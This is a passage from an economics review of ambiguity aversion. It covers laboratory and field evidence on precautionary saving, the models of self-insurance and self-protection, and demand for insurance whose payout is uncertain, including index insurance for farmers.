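The ambiguity group consistently spent a smaller share of its wealth than the optimal plan prescribed, and a smaller share than either of the other groups. The risk group spent too much early in life and too little later, as people usually do in such experiments. When Carbone and Infante pooled all five lives, the two groups differed significantly in every period when saving was possible, except the first. However, each treatment had only one session, so something peculiar to a session could have contributed to the difference.

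The extra saving need not come from ambiguity aversion. Suppose a participant has 20 tokens in the fourth period. The best amount to save is 5.6 if next period's income is certain to be 10, and 6.1 if it is known to be equally likely to be 5 or 15. The best amount rises to 6.8 if the participant believes the chance of 5 is 0.7. A maxmin participant who considers every chance from 0.3 to 0.7 possible would also save 6.8, so researchers cannot tell from a single decision whether a participant is ambiguity averse or has a pessimistic estimate of the odds.

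Carbone and Infante favour the explanation that subjects facing ambiguity held pessimistic beliefs. In the last two simulated lives, this group began to overspend in the first period, which fits people who start out pessimistic and revise their beliefs as they see more draws (25 by the end of the experiment).

Even a participant who isn't pessimistic might save more when the bag is closed. Someone who considers every mix of colours equally likely initially gives each draw an even chance of a low income, but one low income makes another more likely because it suggests that the bag favours them. Before any draw, this person puts the chance of four low incomes in a row at 1 in 5, compared with 1 in 16 when the odds are known to be even. The greater chance of a long run of low incomes justifies a larger buffer. Carbone and Infante's optimal plan misses this effect because it fixes the chance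 of a low income at one half throughout.

*Individual vs. Group Decision Making* (Carbone, Georgalos and Infante, 2019) compares participants' saving over 15-period lives with an optimal plan that does allow for learning. Individuals again saved more under ambiguity than under risk. They also saved more than pairs of participants who discussed each decision, and under ambiguity the pairs stayed closer to the optimal plan. Since many households make financial decisions jointly, experiments on individuals may overstate how much ambiguity affects household saving.

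Unknown odds do not make people more cautious in every respect. In *Background uncertainty does not increase risk aversion in decision making*, participants chose between lotteries, and a wheel of fortune determined whether they kept a 10-euro endowment. Some could see that half of the wheel was winning, and others could see only a small part of it. The uncertain endowment did not make participants more risk averse. The experiment tested choices between lotteries rather than saving.

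### Uncertainty and spending outside the laboratory

The strongest field evidence comes from a randomised trial in a European Central Bank survey. Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Household Spending*, divided 10,248 households in six euro-area countries into five groups in September 2020. The first group learned that professional forecasters, on average, expected growth of 5.6 per cent in 2021. The second learned that the highest and lowest forecasts were 4.8 percentage points apart. The third received both facts, the fourth learned how far forecasts for its own country differed, and a control group received no information.

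Each household stated the lowest and highest growth it thought possible, and the researchers converted that range into a standard deviation. After the treatment, households named three scenarios and gave each a probability. The treatments shifted expected growth and the spread around it by different amounts, so the researchers could estimate the two effects separately.

An increase of one percentage point in this standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between households, cut monthly spending by 3.4 per cent after one month and 3.1 per cent after four. Both standard errors are 1.7 points, so the effect could be considerably smaller or larger. Higher expected growth did not raise spending and, if anything, lowered it slightly. This fits poorly with the idea that households save mainly because they plan for a worse average, although euro-area growth is only a loose guide to a household's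 own income.

The response is far too large for prudence to explain if household incomes only move in line with growth. If the standard deviation of tomorrow's income rose from 1.5 to 2.5, the household with logarithmic utility that earns 100 would save only 0.02 more. Even a household that expected 1 per cent less income in every future year would cut spending by only about 1 per cent. People probably see an uncertain economy as a threat to something larger, such as their job. Consistent with this, Coibion and colleagues find the strongest effects among people who work in riskier sectors or hold riskier investments.

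The trial does not isolate ambiguity. One household might be sure that growth is equally likely to be 0 or 5 per cent, while another has no idea how likely each is. Both could name 0 and 5 as their extremes, and the researchers would record the same uncertainty for both. The question about scenarios asks for exact probabilities, so a household cannot say that it is unsure of them.

Telling people that experts disagree comes closest to an ambiguity treatment, because conflicting forecasts resemble a set of priors. But this information reduced uncertainty on average, because households' own ranges averaged 9.5 points, about twice the gap between the experts' forecasts. It may have reduced both the spread of outcomes households expected and their doubts about the odds.

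Christelis, Georgarakos and colleagues (2015), in *Consumption Uncertainty and Precautionary Saving*, asked a representative sample of Dutch households about their future spending instead. Younger and self-employed people expected more uncertain spending, as did people with riskier incomes. The study then uses these expectations to estimate prudence from the household's condition for the best saving plan. A standard approximation of that condition is

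expected growth in spending ≈ k + ½ · P · (expected squared growth)

where k reflects interest and impatience, and P is relative prudence, the prudence index multiplied by spending. A prudent household that faces more risk spends less now and so expects its spending to grow faster. With logarithmic utility P is 2, and if spending growth averages zero with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, risk adds about one percentage point to expected growth. Coibion and colleagues describe the Dutch results as evidence of strong precautionary saving.

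This method does not isolate ambiguity either, and ambiguity could distort its results. The robust permanent-income consumer has no prudence, but their best guess may still be that their spending will rise, and rise faster when income is more volatile. If people like this reported their best guess, their distrust of the model would appear as prudence in the equation.

Results from other surveys differ on how much uncertainty matters. Coibion and colleagues cite two studies. Ben-David and co-authors (2018) found that more uncertain US households were more cautious about spending and investment, while Khan and Knotek (2011) found that shocks to uncertainty had modest effects at most. Neither result concerns unknown odds specifically.

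Recent survey research has begun to measure imprecise beliefs directly. In *Determinants and Life-Cycle Effects of Survival Ambiguity*, Daminato and Gemmo (2025) drop the usual assumption that people have an exact probability of survival in mind. They study what makes these beliefs imprecise and how the imprecision affects decisions over a lifetime. Survival beliefs are a poor test of whether ambiguity about income raises saving, because fear of an early death can reduce saving. The closest equivalent for income would be to ask workers for the lowest and highest chances of job loss they consider reasonable, then track their saving.

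### A large buffer without ambiguity aversion

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics*, offer a rival explanation for large buffers. Their household is neutral to ambiguity but does not know how long expansions and recessions last. It considers two possibilities. In the first, an expansion has a 20 per cent chance of ending each month and a recession a 30 per cent chance. In the second, which Ma and Zhang estimated from US data and treat as true, these chances are 1.45 and 9.68 per cent. The household gives each possibility a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

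During an expansion, the learner saves more than a fully informed household because it gives some weight to the possibility that good times will end soon. In simulations with two different starting beliefs, the learner's first-period consumption was 12.4 and 17.2 per cent lower than the informed household's. The gap closes as the learner gains experience, but the extra wealth remains. The learner eventually spends more than the informed household, and its spending becomes steadier.

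Suppose the learner starts with equal weights and then sees an unbroken expansion. The table compares this learner with a maxmin household that never rules out either possibility.

| Months of expansion observed | Learner's weight on short expansions | Learner's chance that the expansion ends next month | Maxmin household's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.7% | 20% |
| 6 | 22% | 5.6% | 20% |
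| 12 | 7.6% | 2.9% | 20% |
| 24 | 0.7% | 1.6% | 20% |

Early evidence can also reverse these beliefs. If a recession begins after 12 months, the learner's weight on short expansions rises from 7.6 to 53 per cent. Ma and Zhang find that such revisions make spending more volatile at first.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the calibration. The persistent part of income falls from 1.8539 in an expansion to 0.0165 in a recession, so the household fears losing almost all of its regular earnings. It also starts by ignoring the historical record, which would quickly rule out expansions averaging only five months. The figures of 12.4 and 17.2 per cent therefore show that learning can produce a large buffer, but they are not estimates of how much real households save for this reason.

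### Separating learning from ambiguity aversion

Changes in saving over time provide useful but inconclusive evidence. *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models a household that gives extra weight to the outcomes in which savings are most valuable. Increasing that weight raises saving even if the income process stays the same, and the motive does not fade because the household has nothing to learn. Extra saving that persists after a long, stable record would therefore favour this kind of explanation over learning, but a decline would not rule out ambiguity aversion, since people who dislike ambiguity can also learn and narrow their set of priors. Researchers would need to track annual saving rather than wealth, because a learner's wealth stays high long after the precautionary motive has weakened.

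The spending of poor households in a recession offers a sharper test. In Ma and Zhang's model, these households spend slightly more than they would with full information because they give some weight to a quick recovery. A maxmin household whose worst case can vary with the state of the economy would plan for a long recession, so it would not have this reason to spend more.

An experiment could largely remove the effect of learning by using a single draw. Participants would choose which colour brings the high income, so they would have no reason to think the bag with the unknown mix was stacked against them. Someone who only averages the possibilities would then save the same amount whether or not they knew the mix, while a maxmin participant would save more when the mix was unknown.

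A survey could test whether ambiguity aversion drives saving against real income risk by telling some workers that people like them have a 6 per cent chance of losing their job, and others that the chance is between 2 and 10 per cent. If it does, only those who prefer known odds in bets like Ellsberg's should save more when given the range, and those who prefer unknown odds should save less. The survey should measure these preferences after any learning has taken place. *Ambiguity Aversion and Experiential Learning*, a study of 221 US undergraduates, found that letting participants sample an unknown lottery had a significant effect.

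## Reducing a loss compared with preventing it

A household can save against a loss, which does not prevent it, or spend the money on self-protection, which makes the loss less likely. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced the distinction between self-protection and self-insurance in 1972. *The impact of ambiguity and prudence on prevention decisions* (Berger, 2015) gives everyday examples of both. Airbags and sprinklers are self-insurance because they limit the harm from a crash or fire without preventing either. Driving lessons and burglar alarms are self-protection. Exercise can be both, since it may lower the chance of heart disease and make recovery easier.

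When the probability of a loss is uncertain, ambiguity-averse people will usually pay more for self-insurance, which reduces the size of the loss. They may pay less for self-protection, which reduces its probability, even though people who fear that a loss is likely seem to have the most reason to prevent it.

### Self-protection when the odds are known

Even without ambiguity, more risk-averse people buy more self-insurance but may buy less self-protection, as Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985. This is because self-protection, as Ehrlich and Becker had already noted, "does not redistribute income". The buyer pays for it in every outcome, and if the loss still happens, it is just as large.

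Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, illustrates this with a person who has 200 and a 65 per cent chance of losing 100. Paying 30 would reduce that chance to 35 per cent. Average wealth would stay at 135 and its variance would not change, but someone who pays and still suffers the loss is left with 70 instead of 100. A person with quadratic utility is indifferent to paying, and every prudent person refuses. A person with logarithmic utility would pay at most 27.4. Prudence, which makes people save more against a known risk, makes them less willing to buy this protection. Some laboratory experiments that Peter reviews also found that more prudent people buy less self-protection.

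Bruno Jullien and co-authors proved in 1999 that greater risk aversion raises self-protection if the probability of the loss is below a threshold. This threshold is hard to apply in practice because it depends on people's preferences.

### The distorted loss probability

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, study both kinds of spending with smooth ambiguity preferences. Suppose a household has wealth w and loses L with probability p, but is unsure of p. Its expected utility under each prior is

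U = p·u(w − L) + (1 − p)·u(w)

As in the saving model, each prior counts in proportion to φ′(U), so the household acts as if the loss had the probability

p̂ = E[p·φ′(U)] / E[φ′(U)]

where E is the average over the priors. The pessimism effect makes this distorted probability higher than the average of p.

A household with logarithmic utility has wealth of 100 and may lose 50. The chance of the loss is either 0 or 0.4, and the household gives the two probabilities equal weight. If it is neutral to ambiguity, it acts on the average, 0.2. If it is averse to ambiguity, with φ(U) = −exp(−5U), it gives the higher probability four times the weight of the lower one and acts on 0.32. A maxmin household acts on 0.4.

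Suppose the household can buy one more unit of wealth for use after a loss, and must pay for it whether or not the loss happens. The most it would pay for a small amount of this self-insurance, per unit, is

p̂·u′(w − L) / [ p̂·u′(w − L) + (1 − p̂)·u′(w) ]

The most a household would pay for the extra unit is its expected benefit divided by the expected marginal utility of money, which is the utility the household expects to give up per unit of money paid. In the example, marginal utility is 0.02 after a loss and 0.01 otherwise. The neutral household would pay 0.004/0.012, or 0.33, and the maxmin household would pay 0.008/0.014, or 0.57.

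The corresponding formula for self-protection is

[ u(w) − u(w − L) ] / [ p̂·u′(w − L) + (1 − p̂)·u′(w) ]

This is the price per unit of probability, so the price of a reduction of one percentage point is a hundredth of it. The neutral household would pay 0.0069/0.012, or 0.58, and the maxmin household 0.0069/0.014, or 0.50. (The formula assumes that the chance falls by a point under both priors, which is impossible if one of them is exactly 0. Priors of 0.01 and 0.39 avoid the problem and give the same two prices.)

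The two formulas have the same denominator, but p̂ appears in the numerator only for self-insurance. With prevention, cutting the risk by one percentage point reduces expected harm by the same amount whether the chance falls from 40 to 39 per cent or from 20 to 19. But the payment hurts more when the loss seems more likely, because the household also has to make it in the bad outcome, where money is scarce. The same is true of self-insurance, but a household that thinks the loss more likely also expects to use the extra money more often, and this effect is stronger.

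Alary and colleagues show that the amounts people choose change in the same directions. Suppose an insurer charges 0.30 per unit of cover, one and a half times the average payout. The neutral household buys 9.5 units of cover against the loss of 50, the household with φ(U) = −exp(−5U) buys 29.6, and the maxmin household insures the full loss.

### Effort that also reduces the ambiguity

Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, finds that ambiguity aversion raises spending on both self-insurance and self-protection. The result for self-protection differs from other findings because Snow assumes that effort reduces the chance of a loss by the same proportion under every prior. Suppose one prior puts the chance of burglary at 40 per cent and another puts it at 0. A lock that stops one burglar in ten cuts the first to 36 per cent and leaves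 the second at 0. The gap between the priors shrinks from 40 percentage points to 36, so the lock reduces ambiguity as well as risk.

The price of a small proportional cut in the probability of loss is p̂ times the price of an equal cut in percentage points. In the example, a proportional cut of one per cent is worth 0.12 to the neutral household and 0.20 to the maxmin household. Raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the benefit of the cut but increases the utility lost per unit paid by only a sixth.

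The argument extends to the best level of spending. Let w be wealth after the household has paid for its current protection, and let k be the proportional cut that one more unit of spending would buy. The net benefit of that unit under a prior with loss probability p is

k·p·[ u(w) − u(w − L) ] − [ p·u′(w − L) + (1 − p)·u′(w) ]

This net benefit is a straight line in p, and it is negative when p is 0 because there is then nothing to prevent. A neutral household spends until the net benefit is zero at the average p, so the line must slope upwards. More spending is therefore worthwhile under the bad priors, which an ambiguity-averse household weights more heavily. If effort instead removes the same number of percentage points under every prior, the first term does not depend on p and the line slopes downwards.

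Eliminating a risk is the extreme case of a proportional cut. The neutral household would pay up to 12.9 to be certain of keeping its wealth, and the maxmin household up to 24.2. Alary and colleagues prove that ambiguity aversion always raises the amount people will pay to eliminate a risk, because doing so also eliminates the ambiguity. An ambiguity-averse household might therefore pay more than a neutral one to eliminate a risk, but less to reduce its probability by one percentage point.

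The two papers agree once one specifies what the effort does. Repairing a faulty wire that starts fires in a known one per cent of homes lowers the chance of a fire by about one percentage point, however large the remaining danger is. Alary and colleagues assume effort of this kind, while Snow assumes effort like the lock. Alary and colleagues also consider effort that works best when the danger is low, such as an alarm that deters amateur thieves but not professional gangs. Such effort widens the gap between the priors, and ambiguity aversion reduces the effort further. Berger considers that case implausible and argues that effort usually narrows the range of possible probabilities.

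### Paying before the danger arises

In these examples the household pays at the same time as it faces the loss. More often people act well in advance, as when someone exercises in youth to avoid heart disease in old age. Berger therefore assumes that the household pays today, when its circumstances are certain, and may suffer the loss tomorrow. Doubt about tomorrow then affects only the benefit of the payment, because today's marginal utility does not depend on how likely the loss is.

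The formulas become

self-insurance: a·p̂·u′(w₂ − L) / u′(w₁)

self-protection: a·[ u(w₂) − u(w₂ − L) ] / u′(w₁)

where w₁ and w₂ are wealth today and tomorrow, and a is the future-weight factor from the saving model. It is above 1 if absolute ambiguity aversion is decreasing and exactly 1 if it is constant.

When the household has 100 today and faces the same uncertain loss tomorrow, the pessimistic p̂ no longer raises the cost of self-protection. Reducing the probability of loss by one percentage point is worth 0.69 to both the neutral and the maxmin household. Ambiguity aversion raises this value only if a is above 1, a condition Berger calls ambiguity prudence. If effort instead reduces the probability proportionally, constant ambiguity aversion is enough to raise the value of self-protection. A one per cent cut is then worth 0.14 to the neutral household and 0.28 to the maxmin household.

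Ambiguity prudence can contribute little. With φ(U) = −U⁻⁹, one of the functions with decreasing aversion that made the quadratic household save, the price of a percentage point rises only from 0.693 to 0.696. This increase disappears if φ applies to lifetime utility instead of tomorrow's utility alone.

Berger also considers ambiguity about something other than the chance of the loss. The household in the table has 100 today. In the last two rows, the chance of the loss is known to be 0.2, and the household gives equal weight to the two possibilities shown.

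| What is in doubt | One more unit after a loss: neutral | One more unit after a loss: maxmin | One point less risk: neutral | One point less risk: maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing 50 (0 or 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Size of the loss (25 or 75) | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.39 |
| Wealth without a loss (75 or 125, against 50 with one) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Doubt about the size of the loss makes both self-insurance and self-protection more attractive, because the household plans for a large loss. Doubt about how well off the household will be without a loss does not affect the value of self-insurance here, but it sharply reduces the value of self-protection. For example, workers who are unsure whether their career will pay well plan for low pay, so they see less to gain from preventing an accident that would end it.

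The increase in self-insurance in the second row depends on the measure working against large losses. Suppose a flood barrier leaves the household one unit better off after a loss of 25, but water flows over it in a flood that causes a loss of 75. The barrier is worth 0.13 to the neutral household and nothing to the maxmin household. Berger rules out such cases by assuming that self-insurance is more effective against larger losses. The priors must also meet the same ranking conditions as in the saving model.

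### When the household can also save

Berger's household can't save, which affects the comparison. Peter explains that, with known odds, prudence can favour self-protection when people pay for it a period before the possible loss, but that the one-period results return once people can borrow and lend. Prudent people save, which leaves them less to spend on protection today. Their savings also make a later loss less painful, so avoiding it is worth less.

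Much the same happens under ambiguity. If the interest rate is zero and there is no impatience, the earlier condition for the best amount of saving becomes

u′(today) = a·[ p̂·u′(after a loss) + (1 − p̂)·u′(without one) ]

Substituting this into the two-period formula for self-protection cancels *a* and gives the one-period formula again, with savings added to tomorrow's wealth. Ambiguity prudence therefore no longer gives a reason to protect more, and pessimism again raises the cost.

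Suppose a household has 100 today and 100 tomorrow, and may lose 50 tomorrow with a probability of either 0 or 0.4. The neutral household saves 7.9 and would then pay 0.57 to reduce the probability by one percentage point. The maxmin household saves 13.6 and would pay 0.50. These prices are almost the same as in the one-period example. A household that distrusts its odds may therefore save more and, partly because of those savings, do less to prevent the loss. This substitution does not overturn Snow's result, because a one per cent proportional cut in the probability is still worth more to the maxmin household (0.20) than to the neutral one (0.11).

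### Which losses count as bad outcomes

With more than two outcomes, Alary and colleagues assume that the ambiguity is concentrated in one of them. The household is unsure how likely that outcome is but knows the relative odds of the others. Ambiguity aversion then raises the value of self-insurance against the ambiguous outcome only if that outcome leaves the household with less than the certainty equivalent of the others, which is the sure amount it likes as much as facing them. Otherwise, ambiguity aversion lowers that value.

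A loss can therefore count as a good outcome. Suppose a household with 100 has a probability of either 0 or 0.4 of losing 30. If it avoids that loss, it faces even odds of losing 80 or nothing. This gamble has a certainty equivalent of 44.7, so the household is better off losing 30 and keeping 70. The neutral household would pay 0.11 to receive one more unit if it loses 30. The maxmin household would pay nothing, because in its worst case the loss of 30 has probability 0 and it is certain to face the gamble.

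The result for self-protection also has an exception when wealth after the ambiguous loss is only slightly below the gamble's certainty equivalent. If the ambiguous loss is 60 instead of 30, the household is left with 40, which is worse than the gamble overall. But marginal utility at 40 (0.025) is lower than the gamble's average (0.030), because the gamble may leave only 20. Pessimism about the loss of 60 therefore means that a payment reduces expected utility slightly less, and the amount the household would pay to reduce the risk by one percentage point rises from 0.038 to 0.040.

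If the ambiguity is spread arbitrarily over several outcomes, even the result for ordinary insurance can fail. Alary and colleagues infer this from Gollier's finding that ambiguity aversion can increase risky investment, since buying less insurance also means holding more risk.

### Deductibles

Insurance policies often leave the first part of a loss to the policyholder. Kenneth Arrow proved that if the premium is proportional to the expected payout, the best policy has a straight deductible, which means it pays nothing for losses up to some amount D and covers everything above D. For a given premium, this policy directs the payout to the largest losses, when money is worth most to the policyholder.

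Alary and colleagues show that this remains true under ambiguity aversion if the policyholder doubts only whether a loss will occur and not how large it would be. Arrow's argument then applies under every prior, so a deductible always gives at least as much expected utility as any other policy with the same premium. No weighting of the priors can therefore favour a different design. Ambiguity aversion does reduce the deductible. With only one possible loss, partial cover and a deductible are equivalent, so the households that bought cover of 9.5, 29.6 and 50 against a loss of 50 chose deductibles of 40.5, 20.4 and 0.

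The best insurance policy can be quite different when people are unsure how likely one particular loss is. In a numerical example by Alary and colleagues, a policyholder with wealth of 3 may lose 0, 1 or 2. Under the good prior, losses of 0 and 1 each have a probability of one half, and a loss of 2 is impossible. Under the bad prior, a loss of 2 has a probability of one half, and the other two outcomes have a probability of one quarter each. The premium is 20 per cent above the expected payout, u(c) = −1/c and φ(U) = −exp(−100U). An ambiguity-neutral policyholder would choose a deductible of 0.61 for either loss. The ambiguity-averse policyholder bears 0.59 of the small loss but only 0.37 of the large one, so is richer after the large loss than after the small one. Extra cover against the large loss also reduces the difference in expected utility between the two priors, because the large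 loss is the one whose probability is in doubt.

### Do people behave this way?

An experiment with large sums of money and very small chances of loss supports the prediction for insurance. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2011), many participants would pay nothing for insurance, but fewer refused when the probability was ambiguous than when it was exact. Those willing to pay also offered more under ambiguity. However, raising the ambiguous probability by a factor of 1,000 had almost no effect on what they would pay, and worry explained their offers much better than their estimates of the odds did. The formulas predict the right direction, but the effect they predict depends entirely on the loss probability, so they probably do not describe how these buyers decided.

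There is less evidence on self-protection. Peter reports that an experiment in the 1990s found only weak signs that ambiguity changes how people value either kind of spending. In 2021, Lambregts and co-authors tested demand for insurance that might not pay out, a choice formally equivalent to self-protection, and found that neither ambiguity aversion nor ambiguity prudence affected it. A small effect would be hard to detect in such an experiment. In the example with a loss of 50, doubling the probability the household acts on lowers the price of one percentage point of protection only from 0.58 to 0.50. Field data are scarcer still, and Peter calls the lack of empirical work the literature's biggest shortcoming.

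## Insurance whose payout is itself uncertain

The households in the previous section were unsure how likely a loss was but certain that their insurer would pay, so ambiguity aversion made them buy more cover. Ambiguity aversion makes households buy less when they are instead unsure whether the insurer will pay. Insurers can go bankrupt, dispute claims or delay them, and buyers rarely know how likely any of this is.

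### Paying the premium and receiving nothing

The table uses amounts from an experiment in Biener, Landmann and Santana's *Contract Nonperformance Risk and Uncertainty in Insurance Markets*. The participant starts with 210 Philippine pesos, may lose 150, and can insure the whole loss for 50.

| Outcome | Left without insurance | Left with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 210 | 160 |
| Loss, insurer pays | 60 | 160 |
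| Loss, insurer does not pay | 60 | 10 |

A reliable policy would raise the participant's lowest possible wealth from 60 to 160. This one lowers it to 10.

Suppose the chance of the loss is 30 per cent and the participant has logarithmic utility. The policy is then worth buying only if the insurer leaves fewer than 12.5 per cent of valid claims unpaid. A participant who knows that this failure rate is 10 per cent buys the policy. If the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent, someone who averages the possibilities still buys, but a maxmin participant plans for 20 per cent and refuses.

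Peter and Ying (2017), in *Optimal Insurance Demand when Contract Nonperformance Risk is Perceived as Ambiguous*, prove the general result for smooth ambiguity preferences and a buyer who can choose any amount of cover. The reason is easiest to see in the price of a small first unit of cover. If the insurer fails to pay with probability r, a household would pay at most (1 − r) times the price of self-insurance from the previous section.

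With a known 20 per cent chance of losing 50, the household in that section would pay 0.33 per unit of cover to an insurer it trusted. If r, the chance that the insurer doesn't pay a valid claim, could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, a household that averages over this range would pay 0.27 and a maxmin household 0.20. Once the household has some cover, a higher r also makes the premium more painful, because the household is poorest when it has paid the premium, suffered the loss and received nothing.

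Peter and Ying also find that more ambiguity-averse people buy less cover. As with saving, greater ambiguity need not have the same effect as greater ambiguity aversion. In the published version, *Do you trust your insurer?* (2020), they show that greater ambiguity about the payment can raise or lower demand, and give conditions under which demand falls.

People are often unsure about both the chance of a loss and the chance that the insurance will pay. Suppose the chance of losing the 150 pesos could be anywhere from 20 to 40 per cent. The maxmin participant plans for 40 per cent, which makes insurance worth buying as long as the failure rate is below 20.7 per cent. This participant still plans for a failure rate of 20 per cent, and so now buys the insurance, though only just, after refusing it when the chance of loss was known. Whether ambiguity-averse people buy more or less insurance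 than others therefore depends on which of the two chances they are more unsure about.

### The experiment in the Philippines

Biener and colleagues ran their experiment with 816 people in 42 villages in 2013. The stakes were close to a day's minimum wage for farm work. Participants drew balls from bags to determine whether they suffered the loss and whether the insurer paid.

When the insurer always paid, 87.9 per cent of participants bought the policy, even though it cost 60 pesos rather than the 50 charged when payment was uncertain. When participants knew that one ball in ten meant no payment, 70.7 per cent bought it, and when they did not know how many such balls the bag held, 56.3 per cent did. Not knowing the odds reduced demand by almost as much as the known risk did, though the evidence for this second drop is weaker (p = 0.062).

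The researchers classified people as ambiguity averse if they twice chose a lottery with known contents over one with unknown contents. Among these participants, the unknown odds lowered take-up by 18.2 percentage points. The drop was smaller among other participants, but the difference between the groups was too imprecise to be conclusive.

Pessimism explains the results about as well as ambiguity aversion does, as in Carbone and Infante's saving experiment. Participants facing unknown odds guessed that 2.5 of the ten balls, on average, meant no payment, when the true average was 1. Anyone with logarithmic utility who believed the policy would fail to pay 25 per cent of the time would refuse it even without being averse to ambiguity.

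These guesses improved little with experience. The average guess did not fall over six rounds, although participants could talk to each other after the first round. People whose own claims went unpaid raised their highest guess, but they seemed to ignore what happened to their neighbours.

### Farmers and index insurance

An index policy pays according to a measurement, such as rainfall at a weather station or the average yield of a district, rather than the farmer's own loss. This makes it cheap to run, since nobody has to inspect the fields. But a farmer's crop can fail in a year when the index looks normal, and then the policy pays nothing, as in the last row of the table. Economists call this mismatch basis risk.

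Elabed and Carter (2015), in *Compound-risk aversion, ambiguity and the willingness to pay for microinsurance*, point out that an index policy is a two-stage lottery in which the crop may fail and the index may then miss the failure. Someone who multiplies the probabilities treats a 30 per cent chance followed by a 10 per cent chance as a 3 per cent chance. Many people dislike the two-stage version more than the single 3 per cent chance, which is known as compound-risk aversion. The smooth model can represent this by treating the second stage as a set of priors.

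Elabed and Carter measured aversion to compound risk by playing games for real money with 331 cotton farmers in Mali. According to Carter's slides, *Behavioral Insights for Index Insurance*, the first game measured risk aversion by letting farmers choose cover from a policy with no basis risk. The next game added basis risk of 20 per cent, and the researchers asked farmers what they would pay to remove it. Elabed and Carter classify 57 per cent of the farmers as averse to compound risk. In simulations for Malian cotton farmers, this aversion cuts demand for a conventional index policy by about 13 percentage points, and demand falls faster as basis risk rises.

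The farmers in these games knew the odds, so the results show a dislike of two-stage lotteries and only suggest how farmers would respond to unknown odds. Some of that dislike may come from difficulty with the arithmetic. *Evaluating the Welfare of Index Insurance* (2017) found in a laboratory experiment that people made worse insurance choices, judged by their own risk preferences, when the policy involved compound risk.

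Better contracts can reduce the problem. An index for a small area tracks each farmer's losses more closely, but it also lets a few farmers trigger a payment by working less. *Two Triggers Are Better than One* (Elabed, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a Malian policy that combines an index for a small area with one for a larger area. For the same premium, the chance that a village with low yields receives no payment falls from 45 per cent to 7 per cent. Even so, only 16 of the 58 cooperatives that were offered the policy bought it in the first year.

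### Does ambiguity aversion keep farmers from buying?

Bryan (2018), in *Ambiguity aversion decreases the impact of partial insurance*, argues that partial insurance does less to encourage farmers to try new seeds and fertilisers if they are ambiguity-averse, because they struggle to judge whether the policy lowers their risk at all. The difficulty is greatest with a new crop, because a farmer who doesn't know when the crop will fail can't tell whether index insurance will pay at the right time. Results from two randomised trials, in Malawi and Kenya, fit the theory. But the test compares ambiguity-averse farmers with other farmers, who may also differ from them in other ways.

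A Malawian trial with about 800 farmers shows how hard it is to identify why people turn down insurance. *Insurance, Credit, and Technology Adoption* reports that the farmers were 13 percentage points less likely to take a loan for improved seed if they also had to buy rainfall insurance. Distrust of the policy could explain this, but so could the option to default on the loan, which already gives borrowers some insurance against a bad harvest and may leave them little reason to buy more.

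*Ambiguity and technology adoption under index insurance* (2025) offers a cleaner test, because the experimenter set the amount of ambiguity directly. Even a small amount made farmers with index insurance invest much less in fertiliser, and a large amount reduced their investment further.

Studies of how farmers' attitudes relate to their demand for insurance have produced mixed results. Belissa, Lensink and van Asseldonk (2020), in *Risk and ambiguity aversion behavior in index-based insurance uptake decisions*, found that ambiguity-averse farmers in Ethiopia were less likely to sign up. They measured ambiguity aversion by having farmers choose, for real money, between a known and an unknown mix of coloured pens, whereas Bryan used hypothetical questions.

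*Ambiguity attitudes and demand for weather index insurance* (Cecchi, Lensink and Slingerland, 2023) reports the opposite result among women farmers in Kenya. In the study's game, the chance of a bad harvest was 20 per cent, and the policy failed to pay after 20 per cent of bad harvests, but the women knew neither figure. Among the 136 offered a standard policy, a one-standard-deviation increase in ambiguity aversion raised the amount they would pay by 11 to 12 per cent. This is what the peso example predicts if doubt about the weather outweighs doubt about the policy.

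Cecchi and colleagues also found a positive relationship when they used the Ethiopian measure of ambiguity aversion, so the difference in measures does not explain the disagreement. They attribute the positive relationship to familiarity. All the women had attended a workshop on index insurance, and an earlier trial had offered a random group of them free cover. The relationship was concentrated in that group, although it was statistically clear only when they pooled more of their data.

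*Ambiguity aversion and the adoption of weather index-based insurance* (Lwiza and Barkley, 2025) found no such effect of familiarity in an experiment with 291 Ugandan coffee farmers, 58 per cent of whom were ambiguity averse. Take-up fell with each round, and it fell most among the ambiguity averse. Understanding how a policy works makes it less ambiguous without making it look worse, but watching it perform may not do both.

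For some farmers, a shortage of cash probably matters more than any of these attitudes. In *Time vs State in Insurance*, a trial with 605 Kenyan farmers who grew crops under contract to a company, 72 per cent bought insurance if they could pay at harvest, compared with 5 per cent if they had to pay upfront. Paying later could also ease distrust, because a farmer who hasn't yet paid has less to lose if the insurer disappears. Cecchi and colleagues removed the delay by playing out the whole season in one sitting. They found no clear difference between what women would pay for a standard policy and for one that collected the premium after the harvest, which points towards a shortage of cash as the reason for the Kenyan result. The ambiguity-averse women offered less for the pay-later policy, perhaps because its terms were harder to follow.

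### Insurers that doubt their own estimates

Insurers face ambiguity too. Clarke (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Insurance*, tries to explain why rainfall insurance is so hard to sell in developing countries. Clarke argues that financial institutions behave more like ambiguity-averse people than like maximisers of expected profit. One reason is that regulation requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive bad outcomes. Another is that customers may know more about their risks than the insurer, so a price based on the average estimate may attract mainly those whose risk is above average.

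Selling more policies removes ordinary risk for an insurer, but it does not remove ambiguity. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay 100 with an independent and known chance of 10 per cent. The average claim per policy will be very close to 10, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If all the policies instead share an unknown chance that is either 5 or 15 per cent, the average will be about 5 or about 15 however many policies the insurer sells.

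How much this adds to the premium depends on why the insurer is cautious. An insurer that averages the two estimates but must hold an extra 5 of capital per policy, at a cost of 10 per cent a year, would charge 10.5. A maxmin insurer would charge at least 15.

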